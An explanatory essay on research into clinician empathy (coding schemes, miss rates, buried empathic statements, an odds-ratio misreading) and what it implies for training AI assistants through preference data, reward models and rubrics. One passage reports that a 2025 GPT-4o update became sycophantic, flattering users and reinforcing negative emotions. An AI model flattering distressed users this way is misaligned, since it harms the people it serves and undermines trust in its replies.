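# What research on clinician empathy suggests for training AI assistants to respond to emotional disclosures

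## Clinical empathy and how assistants are trained to reply

Clinical empathy is a clinician's ability to understand what a patient is going through, show that understanding and act on it. For about three decades, researchers have studied it by recording consultations, testing training courses and asking patients what they noticed. AI assistants (general-purpose conversational systems built on large language models) now receive many emotional disclosures like those in the recorded consultations, and the companies that build them must decide what makes a good response.

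Suppose a woman has had a lump biopsied. While her doctor explains when the result will come, she says, "My sister's started out as nothing, too." That evening, someone in the same position types to an assistant, "Biopsy result due Thursday. My sister's started out as nothing too. How long do they usually take to phone?" Both remarks about the sister are emotional disclosures because they imply a worry, even though neither person names a feeling. Each creates an empathic opportunity, a point at which the doctor or assistant could acknowledge that worry. The opportunity is missed if the doctor or assistant discusses only the timing of the result. Randhawa, Raza and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Applicability Modeling for General Health Queries*, cite earlier studies reporting that clinicians miss 70–90% of these opportunities, whereas people who rate assistants' replies tend to give them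 high marks for empathy.

### What medicine means by empathy

A common starting point is a definition from general practice in *Empathy and quality of care* (Mercer and Reynolds, 2002). It says that clinical empathy involves an ability to understand the patient's situation, perspective and feelings, to communicate that understanding and check its accuracy, and to act on it with the patient in a helpful way. In the biopsy case, the doctor would have to understand that the sister's history is what makes Thursday frightening, say something that lets the patient confirm or correct that guess, and then do something useful, such as arranging for the call to come when she has company. The checking is easy to overlook, and a doctor who says "I can see you're worried" has skipped it, whereas asking "Are you thinking about what happened to your sister?" lets the patient say no.

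Other definitions also include understanding and communication but disagree about whether the clinician must feel the patient's emotion. *The Jefferson Scale of Empathy*, a paper on a questionnaire for medical students, uses the psychologist Mohammadreza Hojat's definition of empathy as a mainly cognitive attribute. It combines an understanding of the patient's suffering, rather than a feeling of it, with the ability to communicate that understanding and an intention to help. Hojat reserves "sympathy" for the mainly emotional reaction. His definition also requires less action than Mercer and Reynolds's, since a doctor who intends to help but does nothing could still satisfy it. *Empathy in patient care* (Guidi and Traversa, 2021) starts from a definition that does require feeling, in which the clinician observes an emotion in someone else, feels it, and responds.

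These definitions draw on a distinction between cognitive and affective empathy. Cognitive empathy is the ability to perceive what another person feels and to see the situation from their side. Affective empathy is an emotional response to another person's suffering. Most writers accept that the two can operate together, but they disagree over whether a doctor should want the affective kind at all.

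### Detached concern and emotional resonance

Guidi and Traversa describe "detached concern", the capacity to care about a patient's problem without becoming emotionally involved, as the most sought-after ideal of medical professionalism since the 1950s and 1960s. Its defenders argued that a doctor who is upset may misjudge a difficult diagnosis or hesitate over an invasive treatment, and that one who becomes emotionally involved with every patient will burn out. They also held that distance helps doctors treat all patients as equally deserving of care.

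The psychiatrist and bioethicist Jodi Halpern has made the best-known case against this. *Your pain is not mine* (Stefanello, 2021) sets out her account in order to criticise it. Halpern argues that a doctor's own emotional resonance helps with diagnosis. This resonance is a spontaneous feeling similar to the patient's, such as growing anxious near an anxious person. The doctor notices the feeling and uses it to imagine what in particular is at stake for this patient. In Halpern's account, patients who meet that kind of interest volunteer information they would otherwise have kept back, and they come to trust the doctor enough to follow the treatment. She calls this attitude "engaged curiosity". A doctor who practised it would feel slightly uneasy at the mention of the sister and would ask what happened to her.

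Stefanello objects that resonance is biased. People resonate more readily with those who resemble them, so a doctor who relied on it would understand some patients better than others for bad reasons, and would also suffer distress. Stefanello criticizes purely cognitive empathy too, because imagining oneself into another mind is often inaccurate and can replace the patient's own reading of an illness with the doctor's. Guidi and Traversa, who otherwise side with Halpern, similarly object that a doctor who simulates the patient is limited by what the doctor can imagine. These criticisms make Mercer and Reynolds's requirement to check seem the most defensible part of the definition, because the patient can correct the doctor's first guess whether it came from feeling or from inference.

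The argument continues. *Comparison of empathy profiles of medical students* (2024) describes a mostly cognitive view of empathy as widespread in research on medical education. In *Between scientific capital and emotional capital* (2026), a Swedish medical student says doctors learn to disconnect their empathy as a coping strategy.

Much of it, though, concerns what happens inside the doctor, which patients cannot observe directly. It helps to distinguish felt empathy, which is the clinician's own state, from expressed empathy, which is what the clinician says and does, and perceived empathy, which is how empathic the behaviour seems to whoever judges it. These can easily differ. A doctor may be moved by the story of the sister and say nothing, while another may produce a well-practised sentence while thinking about the next appointment. For *Patient and Practitioner Perspectives on the Definition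 and Measurement of Therapeutic Empathy*, Bennett-Weston and Howick (2025) interviewed patients and practitioners, who emphasised expression. They thought a practitioner had to show interest or emotional engagement as well as feel it. One patient said that it was about "acting like they care". Bennett-Weston and Howick also cite earlier research in which clinicians' ratings of their own empathy diverged from their patients' ratings. A questionnaire for doctors and one for patients may measure different things even if both have "empathy" in the title.

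If showing empathy is what matters, a doctor may be tempted to show it without understanding the patient. Stefanello calls this "fake empathy", a standardised set of expressions that mimics the process of understanding. On this view, the doctor learns nothing about the patient from it, and patients who recognise it may trust the doctor less. The broader term "formulaic empathy" covers stock phrases of sympathy that would fit almost any case, including those a doctor says sincerely.

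Some messages call for no empathy beyond ordinary courtesy. Randhawa and colleagues built a scheme for judging this before anyone writes a reply. An annotator reads a patient's query and decides separately whether it calls for an emotional reaction, such as warmth or concern, and whether it calls for an interpretation, which is a statement that shows understanding of the patient's feelings or experiences. Purely factual, routine or hypothetical questions call for neither. "How long do they usually take to phone?" would be such a question on its own. With the sentence about the sister, the message calls for an interpretation, because the scheme lists distressing uncertainty about one's health as a cue for one.

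### How training shapes an assistant's manner

A language model is first trained to continue text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a large model at this stage that receives the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplies the right name, then continues with loosely related facts about governors, senators and the calendar. Given the message about the biopsy, such a model might write more of the message. An assistant's manner comes from later stages of training, which developers call post-training.

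OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the company's developers first fine-tune a base model on a broad set of ideal responses, some written by people and some by existing models. This makes the model more likely to produce text like the examples. If the human writers opened every answer to a sad message with an apology, the model would acquire that habit at this stage.

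Good examples are hard to write, however, and choosing the better of two answers is far easier than writing it. Lambert makes this point about both people and models in *Lecture 8*, a talk on preference data. Lambert adds that developers use preferences where no answer is simply correct, and gives "Which tone is kinder?" as one example. Usually, a model writes two candidate answers to the same query and a human annotator chooses between them (*Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, 2025).

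For the biopsy message the annotator might see these two:

- **Reply A:** "I'm so sorry you're going through this. Waiting for results is incredibly hard, and whatever you're feeling is completely valid. Clinics differ, so ring yours tomorrow and ask when they expect to call."
- **Reply B:** "Clinics differ, so ring yours tomorrow and ask when they expect to call. You mentioned your sister. What happened with her?"

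Replies A and B give the same practical advice. Reply A includes two sentences of sympathy that would suit a job interview or a divorce about as well as a biopsy. Reply B has no sympathetic words, but it responds to the one thing the user disclosed and leaves room for them to say more. One annotator might prefer A because it sounds warm, and another might prefer B because it sounds attentive. A third might find B's question intrusive, or might pick A because it is longer and seems to have taken more effort. In its simplest form, the procedure records only which reply each annotator chose, not why.

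Developers then use many thousands of such choices to train a reward model, a second model that takes a message and a reply and returns a single number. The standard link between numbers and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. If the reward model gives the replies scores r_A and r_B, the formula puts the probability that an annotator prefers A at

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

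With scores of 1.5 and 0.5, the difference is 1 and the probability is about 73%. Equal scores give 50%. Training adjusts the reward model so that the formula assigns higher probabilities to the choices annotators made. If they mostly chose replies like A, replies like A get higher scores, including replies to messages no annotator saw.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that the calculation depends only on the difference between the two scores. The data therefore don't set a level at which a reply is empathic enough. If both candidates ignored the sister, one would still win, and the reward model would learn to favour it.

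In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the assistant writes replies to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes higher-scoring replies more likely and lower-scoring ones less likely. Over many rounds, a small preference in the data can become a habit. Lambert describes the preference stage as largely about style, which is why it matters so much for replies to emotional messages. According to the lecture, a reward model's single score combines helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length with the annotator's psychology and culture and the interface on which the annotator made the choice.

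A paid annotator reading a stranger's message about a biopsy is a bystander, so the annotator's choice records empathy as an onlooker perceives it. The procedure scores only text, so it does not measure felt empathy, whether or not language models have feelings.

Users can also supply a reward signal, which is a score that training pushes the model's replies to increase. A thumbs-up from the person who made the disclosure resembles a patient's own rating of a doctor. OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in an April 2025 update to its model GPT-4o. The updated model became noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. The company said that several changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check,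 and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift because it sometimes favours more agreeable answers. A thumbs-up doesn't show whether a reply helped, because a person in distress can like one that does them no good.

Rubrics are a newer way to produce the score. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check an answer against a known solution or a test. No such check exists for a reply about someone's sister, so developers write down what a good reply should do. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, define a rubric as a structured set of explicit criteria for assessing a model's output, and trace the idea to educational measurement. Some rubrics grade several qualities on a scale. Others use yes-or-no items, so the marker only has to decide whether something is present. The marker is often an LLM judge, a language model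 that scores replies instead of a person. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a judge assesses each criterion and a formula combines the results into a single reward, and notes that it depends strongly on the quality of whatever does the checking.

The wording of the criteria matters at least as much. A rubric might reasonably include the item "The reply acknowledges the user's feelings". Reply A passes it, but a strict judge would fail Reply B because it names no feeling. If the item were "The reply responds to something specific that the user disclosed", Reply B would pass and Reply A would fail. Both items sound like empathy to the person drafting them, but after enough rounds of reinforcement learning they could produce assistants that reply in quite different ways.

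Medical schools have long taught and graded expressions of empathy. *Digital clinical empathy in a live chat* (2024) describes clinical empathy as a skill that clinicians can learn, and promoting it as an integral part of their training. Schools commonly grade it in an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), where actors play patients and examiners mark the candidate against a checklist. The references in *Humanising medical practice* include a 1998 paper on assessing empathy in an examination with simulated patients. A candidate who knows that the checklist has a line for acknowledging emotion can learn a sentence that earns the mark, then keep using it with real patients. Developers who score an AI assistant's replies are setting a similar examination, which the assistant will take many thousands of times. Medicine's records can therefore help developers work out what such measures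 of empathy capture and what they distort.

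## Recorded consultations: how often clinicians answer emotional cues

Doctors and patients may soon forget how the doctor answered a brief remark like "My sister's started out as nothing, too," so researchers record consultations and count how often clinicians respond to such cues. Their results vary widely. In one set of lung cancer consultations, physicians answered 10% of the empathic opportunities, while *Characteristics of Physician Empathetic Statements* found that physicians in pediatric intensive care conferences responded with empathy to 74% of the emotions that families expressed. Some of that gap, possibly most of it, comes from how the researchers counted.

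### From a recording to a rate

Researchers record visits on audio or video and usually transcribe them. Coders mark each patient statement that fits a written definition of an empathic opportunity, then code what the clinician did next. The response rate is the share of opportunities that received an empathic reply, and the miss rate is the remainder.

Every step needs judgement, so two people usually code some of the same material separately and compare results. Simple percentage agreement can mislead when one of the codes is rare. Suppose two coders each label 13% of replies "empathic" at random. They will still agree on 77% of replies, mostly because both said "not empathic". Researchers correct for this with Cohen's kappa:

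$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the coders' actual agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If the two coders in the example agreed on 80% of replies, their kappa would be only about 0.12.

Shetty, Gregor and colleagues (2026), in *Defining and Assessing Empathic Communication in Patient Portal Secure Messages*, required a kappa of at least 0.75 for agreement between coders. Their coders reached 0.91 when grading clinicians' replies but only 0.77 when deciding whether a patient's message contained an opportunity for empathy. They also tried to code how intense each opportunity was, but gave up because they could not judge intensity from text. Even a high kappa shows only that the coders agreed with each other, and patients might have judged the same messages differently.

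### Continuers and terminators

Much of this research builds on *A model of empathic communication in the medical interview* (1997), by Suchman and colleagues. They studied 11 transcripts and 12 videotapes of primary care visits to 21 physicians, and settled each classification by discussion. Patients seldom named an emotion unprompted and tended to offer clues instead.

In the resulting model, a clue to the patient's feeling is a potential empathic opportunity. If the doctor invites the patient to say more, the patient may state the feeling outright. That statement is a direct opportunity, which the doctor can then acknowledge. A reply that encourages the patient to go on is a continuer, and one that cuts the exchange off is a terminator. A doctor can use a terminator after either a clue or a direct statement. In most of the visits, doctors let both pass and returned to the previous topic,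 usually the patient's symptoms.

Terminators can be sensible medical questions. *An Empirical Approach to Talking with Cancer Patients*, a set of teaching slides by Tulsky, gives the example of a woman describing how her breasts hardened while she was taking estrogen. She adds, "You know how you get sorta scared?" The doctor asks how long she was on the estrogen. She says about six months, and the conversation moves on to the date of her hysterectomy. In a contrasting example, a patient says she dreads another operation, and the doctor remarks that she seems upset and a little teary-eyed. This remark lets the patient keep talking about the dread, even though it isn't a question.

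### Grading the reply

Sorting responses into continuers and terminators puts a curt "uh-huh" in the same class as a careful medical answer. In *Empathic communication and gender in the physician–patient encounter*, Bylund and Makoul (2002) developed the Empathic Communication Coding System (ECCS) to make finer distinctions. Its coders look for a patient's clear and direct statement of an emotion, progress or a challenge. "We just got married" counts as progress, and a patient saying they lack the energy to do a job properly counts as a challenge. Bylund and Makoul deliberately left out hints, reasoning that a physician who ignores an explicit statement is unlikely to answer a subtle one.

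The coders then place the reply on one of six levels. If a patient says that headaches make it hard to work, the replies might be:

- **Level 0, denial:** the doctor changes the subject or contradicts the patient.
- **Level 1, perfunctory recognition:** the doctor says "uh-huh" while typing.
- **Level 2, implicit recognition:** the doctor picks up a side issue and asks how business is going.
- **Level 3, acknowledgment:** the doctor addresses the central issue, for example by restating it, asking about it or giving advice.
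- **Level 4, confirmation:** the doctor treats the difficulty as legitimate, perhaps by saying that it must be hard to concentrate.
- **Level 5, shared feeling or experience:** the doctor mentions having had the same trouble.

To test the order of the levels, Bylund and Makoul had actors playing patients rate first-year medical students for empathy on a six-point scale. Acknowledgment earned an average of 4.40, confirmation 5.42 and shared feeling 5.77, which supports the order of the upper levels. Only one of the 145 students gave a reply below Level 3, so the test provides almost no evidence about the lower levels. The actors' ratings of acknowledgment also varied far more than their ratings of confirmation, which suggests that a plain, direct answer can seem either attentive or cold.

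The Verona Coding Definitions of Emotional Sequences (VR-CoDES) cover hints in more detail. Their manual, *VR CODES* (2017) by the Verona Network on Sequence Analysis, separates a concern, in which the patient names a current or recent unpleasant emotion, from a cue, which only suggests one. "I have cancer" counts as a cue if the patient says it in a way that makes it stand out, but not if the patient is reciting a medical history. Coders also note whether the clinician prompted the remark or the patient volunteered it.

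Coders judge separately whether the clinician's reply referred explicitly to the cue or concern and whether it left room to say more about it. A doctor who stays silent leaves room without referring to the cue, whereas one who says, "We'll come back to your worry about the scan," refers to the worry but closes the topic. The manual divides the four resulting groups into 17 specific codes, none of which rates a reply as adequate. Del Piccolo, Finset and colleagues (2017) present this neutrality about what makes a good reply as a principle of the coding in *Verona Coding Definitions of Emotional Sequences (VR-CoDES)*, an article on the thinking behind the system.

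### Rates in cancer clinics

The 10% figure comes from a Veterans Affairs hospital in the southern United States. Researchers there analysed 20 recorded consultations between lung cancer patients and nine surgeons and oncologists. They found 384 empathic opportunities, including symptoms, fears of dying, links to smoking, mistrust of medical care and confusion about the state of the disease. Physicians responded with empathy to 39 of these. Otherwise they gave little emotional support and often moved to a medical question or statement.

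Half of the empathic statements came in the last third of the visit, although patients raised concerns evenly throughout. The doctors seem to have dealt with medical matters first. A patient who mentioned a fear of dying in the fifth minute might have waited until the end for any sign that the doctor had noticed. Del Piccolo and colleagues warn that a clinician who plans to answer a cue later will probably forget.

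A larger study, led by the social psychologist Kathryn Pollak, covered 398 visits by 270 patients with advanced cancer to 51 oncologists. Coders looked for negative emotions that patients expressed directly or indirectly. Duke Health's *Cancer Patients' Emotional Concerns Frequently Go Unrecognized By Their Doctors* (2007) gives "Does this mean I'm going to die?" as an example of indirect expression. An oncologist's reply counted as empathic if it legitimised the emotion, praised the patient's strength, offered support or asked the patient to say more.

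Tulsky, the study's senior investigator, reports 292 empathic opportunities, of which 79 (27%) received continuers and 213 received terminators. The Duke press release quotes Pollak as putting the empathic share at 22%. Both figures are averages, and the oncologists varied widely. Across about eight visits each, 41% of them made no empathic statements. Pollak's team found that younger oncologists, and those who had described themselves as more emotional than technical, used more empathic language.

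In a small pilot study of first visits to a cancer clinic, Easter and Beach (2004), in *Competent Patient Care Is Dependent upon Attending to Empathic Opportunities*, found that eight physicians missed 70% of 160 empathic opportunities. Even a brief acknowledgment could count as a response. When a melanoma patient said that her doctors had caught the cancer early enough, a surgical resident answered "Okay. Good," and the researchers counted it. Later she said she hoped she had caught it early enough, and the resident answered with information about survival and lymph node biopsy. The researchers counted that reply as a miss. It probably told her more than the first reply about whether her hope was justified, but it did not respond to her wish for reassurance.

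### Rates in written messages

A clinician who answers in writing can reread the patient's words and revise the reply. Shetty and colleagues studied how clinicians at Geisinger, a large health system in Pennsylvania, used that opportunity. They drew on messages that patients sent to family practice clinics between 2018 and 2023 through a patient portal, the secure website where patients see their records and write to staff. They adapted the ECCS to text and dropped the perfunctory level, which depends on behavior such as a doctor facing away.

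Of 1,100 coded messages, 576 contained an opportunity for empathy. Of these, 539 included a challenge, such as a symptom, a failed treatment or a prescription sent to the wrong pharmacy, but only 100 included a stated emotion. Clinicians sent 483 replies, and 64 (13.2%) reached confirmation or shared feeling, which Shetty and colleagues treated as expressions of empathy. These could be as brief as "I'm sorry you have to deal with that." Another 328 replies were acknowledgments, in which the clinician addressed the problem but said nothing about what it was like to have it.

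The remaining 130 messages got no direct reply in the same thread. Shetty and colleagues picked 30 of these at random and searched each patient's record for the following 48 hours. In nine cases, the clinician had probably seen no need to answer, for instance because the patient was only reporting a plan. In seven, someone had phoned, refilled a prescription or taken some other action, and in six the reply was in another thread. They found no explanation in the record for the other eight. If the sample is typical, about 35 of the 130 messages have no explanation in the record, and counting every silence as a miss would be wrong in most cases.

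Health coaches appear to have done much better. In *Digital empathy in behaviour change interventions*, Rey Velasco, Demjén and Skinner (2024) asked coaches to answer ten real messages from women in a trial of coaching to prevent diabetes in pregnancy. They divided the messages into clauses that each offered an opportunity for empathy, and reported that coaches answered about 85% of them.

That figure, however, is the share of clauses that at least one of nine coaches answered. Rey Velasco and colleagues also divided the number of responses by the number of chances that all nine coaches had to respond, and got about 24%. This gap is expected when nine coaches are counted together. If each coach had answered a random 24% of the clauses, the chance that all nine would leave a given clause unanswered would be 0.76⁹, or about 8%, so about 92% of clauses would have received at least one response.

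Unlike a family doctor, the coaches had also trained in supportive techniques, received a list of them before the exercise, and had two weeks for each round. The coding was generous too. When one patient wrote that the next two weeks at work would be extremely busy, a coach suggested fitting in a walk after lunch, and Rey Velasco and colleagues coded this suggestion as drawing out the patient's feelings and views. The coaches' rate of 24% is close to the oncologists' rate even with a looser definition, so the coaches seem a poor model of what clinicians could achieve in text.

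### One message under three schemes

Suppose the woman waiting for her biopsy result writes to her doctor through a portal: "Biopsy result due Thursday. My sister's started out as nothing too. How long do they usually take to phone?" The doctor replies, "Usually by mid-afternoon. What happened with your sister?"

Pollak's coders would probably treat the sentence about the sister as an indirect expression of fear. The doctor has asked the patient to say more, so the reply is a continuer. The response rate for this message is therefore 100%.

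Under the original ECCS rules, the sentence might not count, because the patient has not directly stated an emotion, progress or a challenge. The message would then be left out of the calculation. The Geisinger coders were more inclusive, accepting abnormal test results and scheduled operations as challenges, so they might well have accepted a pending biopsy. But they would probably have classed the doctor's question as an acknowledgment, which is below their threshold, and the rate would be 0%. Had the doctor written, "Usually by mid-afternoon. So sorry you're having to wait," the reply would probably have been a confirmation, and the rate would have been 100% even though the doctor ignored the sister.

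A VR-CoDES coder would mark the sentence as a cue because it mentions a stressful event and stands out from a practical question. The doctor's question refers to the cue explicitly and leaves room for the patient to say more. The coder would record both features but would not score the response as a pass or fail, so there would be no pass rate to calculate. The sympathetic version does not mention the sister, so the coder would class it as non-explicit and would then have to decide whether it left the patient room to say more.

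The published studies vary in the same ways. Some of the figures below come from dividing the researchers' own counts.

| Study | Opportunities found | What counts as an answer | Share answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer visits, Veterans Affairs hospital | 19 per visit | An empathic response | 10% |
| Advanced cancer visits (Tulsky) | 0.7 per visit | A continuer | 27% |
| First oncology visits (Easter and Beach) | 10 per visit | Any recognisable connection, however brief | 30% |
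| Internists' visits (Bylund and Makoul) | 2.5 per visit, in visits with at least one | Confirmation or higher | 16% |
| The same visits | The same | Acknowledgment or higher | 82% |
| Portal messages (Shetty and colleagues) | In 52% of messages | Confirmation or higher | 13% of replies |
| The same messages | The same | Acknowledgment or higher | 81% of replies |

The lung cancer researchers found about 26 times as many opportunities per visit as Pollak's team did, although both studied people with cancer. Differences in how forthcoming the patients were are unlikely to explain the whole gap. The lung cancer study, at a Veterans Affairs hospital, counted symptoms, beliefs and confusion, while Pollak's team looked for negative emotion. A broad definition includes many remarks that a doctor would not think of as emotional, which tends to lower the response rate.

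The threshold for what counts as an answer matters just as much. In the same recordings, Bylund and Makoul's internists answered 82% of opportunities if acknowledgment counts and 16% if it doesn't. The threshold also affects the common claim that clinicians miss 70–90% of opportunities. *Structured analysis of empathic opportunities and physician responses*, a study of lung cancer visits, gives that range in its abstract for cancer consultations, and the three cancer studies in the table fit it. The range does not apply to medicine in general. Anyone who uses these codes to score an AI assistant will also have to choose a threshold.

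Comparisons between studies that use the same coding scheme are safer. Bylund and Makoul's internists spoke to patients face to face around 2000, and the Geisinger clinicians typed their replies about two decades later. Both groups mostly responded with acknowledgment, and about one in seven responses reached the level of confirmation or higher. The Geisinger rate would fall to at most 11% if it were calculated from all 576 messages instead of the 483 replies. Even so, the similarity suggests that primary care clinicians usually give a direct, practical answer in either medium.

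### Why clinicians let worries pass

Lack of time is the obvious explanation, but how convincing it is depends on which study's count of missed opportunities one uses. In Pollak's study, 82% of empathic responses led to further discussion, which according to Tulsky lasted 21 seconds. With 213 terminators over 398 visits, answering every missed opportunity would have added about 11 seconds to the average visit. But the lung cancer physicians missed about 17 opportunities per visit, and answering them all at 21 seconds each would have added about six minutes.

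In a written message, a sympathetic sentence takes only a few seconds to type. Shetty and colleagues doubt that efficiency alone explains why so few clinicians wrote one. They cite research in which clinicians worried about encouraging too many messages. A doctor may therefore leave out the sympathetic sentence to avoid prompting a reply.

The evidence for a biomedical focus is stronger. In several of these studies, physicians who were evidently listening turned from a feeling to a symptom or a treatment. Tulsky cites an Australian study in which nine oncologists responded to 72% of their patients' cues for information but only 28% of their emotional cues. Neither time pressure nor inattention would by itself produce that difference. These doctors heard what patients said and responded based on whether it was relevant to the medical task.

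Patients also express some worries vaguely, which makes them hard to notice. Del Piccolo and colleagues cite research in which experienced general practitioners missed 53% of verbal cues from simulated patients, and other work in which they missed 60% from real ones. But vagueness can't fully explain the missed cues, because Suchman's team saw physicians pass over emotions that patients had stated outright. The health coaches, who had the words in writing, responded to implicit and explicit opportunities at almost the same rate.

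The remaining explanation is discomfort, which recordings can suggest but hardly prove. In an exchange that Easter and Beach examine, the surgical resident hesitates repeatedly while asking the melanoma patient whether she ever had chemotherapy or immunotherapy, and neither of them says "cancer". After the patient's remark about catching it early, there is a one-second silence. The resident asks how she has been feeling lately, then immediately narrows the question to fevers, chills, night sweats and loss of appetite. Easter and Beach read this as a retreat from an emotional question the resident had started to ask, but a nervous trainee trying to remember a checklist might sound much the same.

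Clinicians seem to find good news easier to respond to. In *Structured analysis of empathic opportunities and physician responses*, physicians were most likely to show high empathy when patients reported progress. The coaches also answered implied self-praise more often than other cues, usually with praise. Unease with distress could explain this, but it is also easier to write "well done" than a good answer to someone who is frightened.

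### Whether every opportunity needs an empathic reply

A patient at Geisinger wrote that one skin cream wasn't working and asked for another by name, which Shetty and colleagues give as an example of a challenge. If a doctor simply sent the new prescription with a note saying so, many patients would have the reply they wanted. That reply would acknowledge the challenge but still count among the 87% that expressed no empathy.

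The developers of the coding systems largely accept that clinicians need not explore every emotional cue. According to the Verona Network on Sequence Analysis, a concern may or may not require exploration. Based on their surveys of patients, Bylund and Makoul thought that acknowledgment and confirmation both met patients' expectations of an empathic doctor. Shetty and colleagues accept that acknowledgment may be enough for a simple request, but add that mental health care may need a higher standard than theirs.

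The data can be read less severely than the headline rate suggests. Only 57 of the 483 replies, about 12%, denied the patient's point or avoided it. One patient described months of pain that had become unbearable, asked what the MRI had shown, and got two short sentences about booking an appointment. Few people would defend that reply, even if they think routine messages, such as those about skin cream, don't need sympathy. Some of the 328 acknowledgments went to patients who wanted a prescription and others to patients who had hoped for something more, but the codes can't be used to tell them apart.

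Broadbridge and Venetis (2024), in *Examining the role of pre-visit anxiety on patient uncertainty*, compared recordings of 51 breast cancer consultations with questionnaires that patients completed before and after. The rate of missed opportunities to respond to emotional cues did not predict how uncertain patients felt about their illness afterwards. Patients whose surgeon gave more positive responses tended to feel less uncertain, but the result fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). All 51 patients saw the same surgeon, so the study is too small and narrow to show that missed opportunities are harmless, though it is some evidence against assuming that every one does harm.

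Suchman's team noticed that when physicians cut off an emotional topic, some patients brought it up again, sometimes repeatedly and with growing intensity, a sign that they had wanted an answer. Patients who let the subject drop may have been satisfied with the medical reply, or they may have concluded that the doctor did not want to hear about it.

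## Recorded consultations: what patients say after an empathic statement

Counting how often clinicians respond to patients' emotional cues doesn't show whether the responses helped. The patient's next remark is better evidence. Tessie October, an intensive care doctor, and colleagues collected such remarks for *Characteristics of Physician Empathetic Statements During Pediatric Intensive Care Conferences* (2018), and their main result supports saying something kind and then stopping.

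Researchers recorded 68 meetings at a children's hospital in Washington, DC, in which doctors and the family of a critically ill child discussed a medical decision. Most often, the decision was whether to give the child a tracheostomy, a surgical opening in the windpipe for breathing. The meetings involved 30 doctors and 179 relatives. Coders looked for any statement in which a doctor tried to show that they understood or shared the family's emotions, and sorted these statements using NURSE, a mnemonic that doctors learn for responding to emotion.

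| NURSE category | Example from the meetings | Statements |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the emotion | "It sounds like you were anxious" | 48 (13%) |
| Understanding it | "This has to be the hardest thing you've ever gone through." | 110 (30%) |
| Respecting the family's role | "You guys have been remarkably ahead of us in everything." | 90 (25%) |
| Supporting the family | "We are here to support you." | 83 (23%) |
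| Exploring what they feel | Asking a father who has said little for his thoughts | 33 (9%) |

Exploring is the only category in which physicians ask the family for anything, and they did it least. Statements of understanding were the most common, perhaps because a doctor can say "I completely understand" without working out what the other person feels. Oncologists seem to have a similar habit. According to *The Use of Expectancy and Empathy When Communicating With Patients*, clinicians expressed understanding in 64% of consultations about advanced breast cancer and named the patient's emotion in 9%.

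### Buried empathy

The coders also noted what came after each of the 364 statements. They called a statement unburied if the physician then paused so that the family could respond, which happened 224 times. The other 140 were buried, meaning that someone on the medical side kept talking or closed the exchange:

- In 72 cases, the same physician went on to give more medical information.
- In 34, the physician joined the sympathy to a medical point with "but". One doctor supported a family's hopes and prayers for a miracle, but added that nobody so ill for so long had recovered.
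- In 27, a second physician spoke next. After one doctor said, "I understand your frustration," another began to explain biomarkers.
- In seven, the physician asked a closed question, such as "Okay?"

An assistant's reply arrives all at once, so any empathic statement followed by advice counts as buried under this definition, although the user can still respond to it.

The physicians missed a further 125 opportunities altogether. They gave a medical statement in 44 of these cases, contradicted the feeling in 29, changed the subject in 29, ignored the remark in 20 and passed responsibility to a colleague in three. One parent, nervous about going home with a chest tube, said that it scared them. The physician explained at length what would go wrong without the tube. If the physician had begun with one sympathetic sentence, this reply would have counted as buried rather than missed, but the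 family would have had no more chance to talk about being scared.

The 74% response rate from these meetings therefore looks high partly because it includes buried statements. If only unburied ones counted, the rate would be about 46% (224 out of 489).

Social workers and nurses did better than physicians when they expressed empathy. Every meeting included at least one staff member who wasn't a physician, but in 47 of the 68 meetings these colleagues offered no empathy. In the other 21 they made 53 empathic statements, 46 of them unburied. They may have done better simply because they had less medical information to deliver.

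### What "18 times more likely" means

October and colleagues sorted what the families did next into three groups. "Alliance" responses included talking further about hopes and fears, thanking the physician, agreeing and crying. "Cognitive" responses continued the medical discussion. In the third group, the family gave no response.

| What the family did next | After 224 unburied statements | After 140 buried statements |
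|---|---|---|
| Shared hopes or fears | 95 (42%) | 11 (8%) |
| Gave thanks | 26 (12%) | 1 (1%) |
| Agreed | 25 (11%) | 5 (4%) |
| Cried or asked for a moment | 14 (6%) | 0 |
| **All alliance responses** | **160 (71%)** | **17 (12%)** |
| Continued the medical talk | 57 (25%) | 69 (49%) |
| Gave no response | 7 (3%) | 54 (39%) |

The figure that people remember from this study is 18, which is an odds ratio. The odds of an event are the number of times it happened divided by the number of times it didn't. Families gave an alliance response to 160 unburied statements and not to the other 64, and to 17 buried statements and not to the other 123:

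$$\text{odds ratio} = \frac{160/64}{17/123} = \frac{2.50}{0.138} \approx 18$$

"How many times more likely" is a question about proportions, and it has a smaller answer:

$$\text{ratio of proportions} = \frac{160/224}{17/140} = \frac{71.4\%}{12.1\%} \approx 5.9$$

An odds ratio is close to the ratio of the probabilities when an event is rare, but the two diverge when it is common. If a probability rises from 50% to 90%, the ratio of the probabilities is 1.8, but the odds rise from 1 to 9, so the odds ratio is 9.

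Families were about six times as likely to give an alliance response, but the opening summary of October and colleagues' article says "18-fold more likely". The 18-fold figure refers to odds, as the article's results section correctly reports. October used the same "more likely" wording in *How Doctors Communicate Empathy Critical to Family-Physician Partnership*, an interview about the study, and Pallimed (2018), a palliative care blog, repeated it.

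The same sentence also misdescribes the outcome. The summary and the interview both say that families shared things such as hopes and fears, but the figure of 18 also covers thanks, tears and agreement. One relative was counted as agreeing for saying it would be a good idea to talk to the tracheostomy nurse. For hopes and fears alone, the proportions are 42% and 8%, about a fivefold difference, and the odds ratio is 8.6.

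The definitions of "buried" and "no response" also overlap. Coders recorded "no response" when a physician asked a closed question or a colleague interrupted, and both are also ways to bury a statement. Some of the contrast therefore comes from the definitions rather than from how families reacted. Excluding every case of no response leaves 160 alliance responses out of 217 (74%) after unburied statements and 17 out of 86 (20%) after buried ones, so families who did reply were still nearly four times as likely to give an alliance response after an unburied statement.

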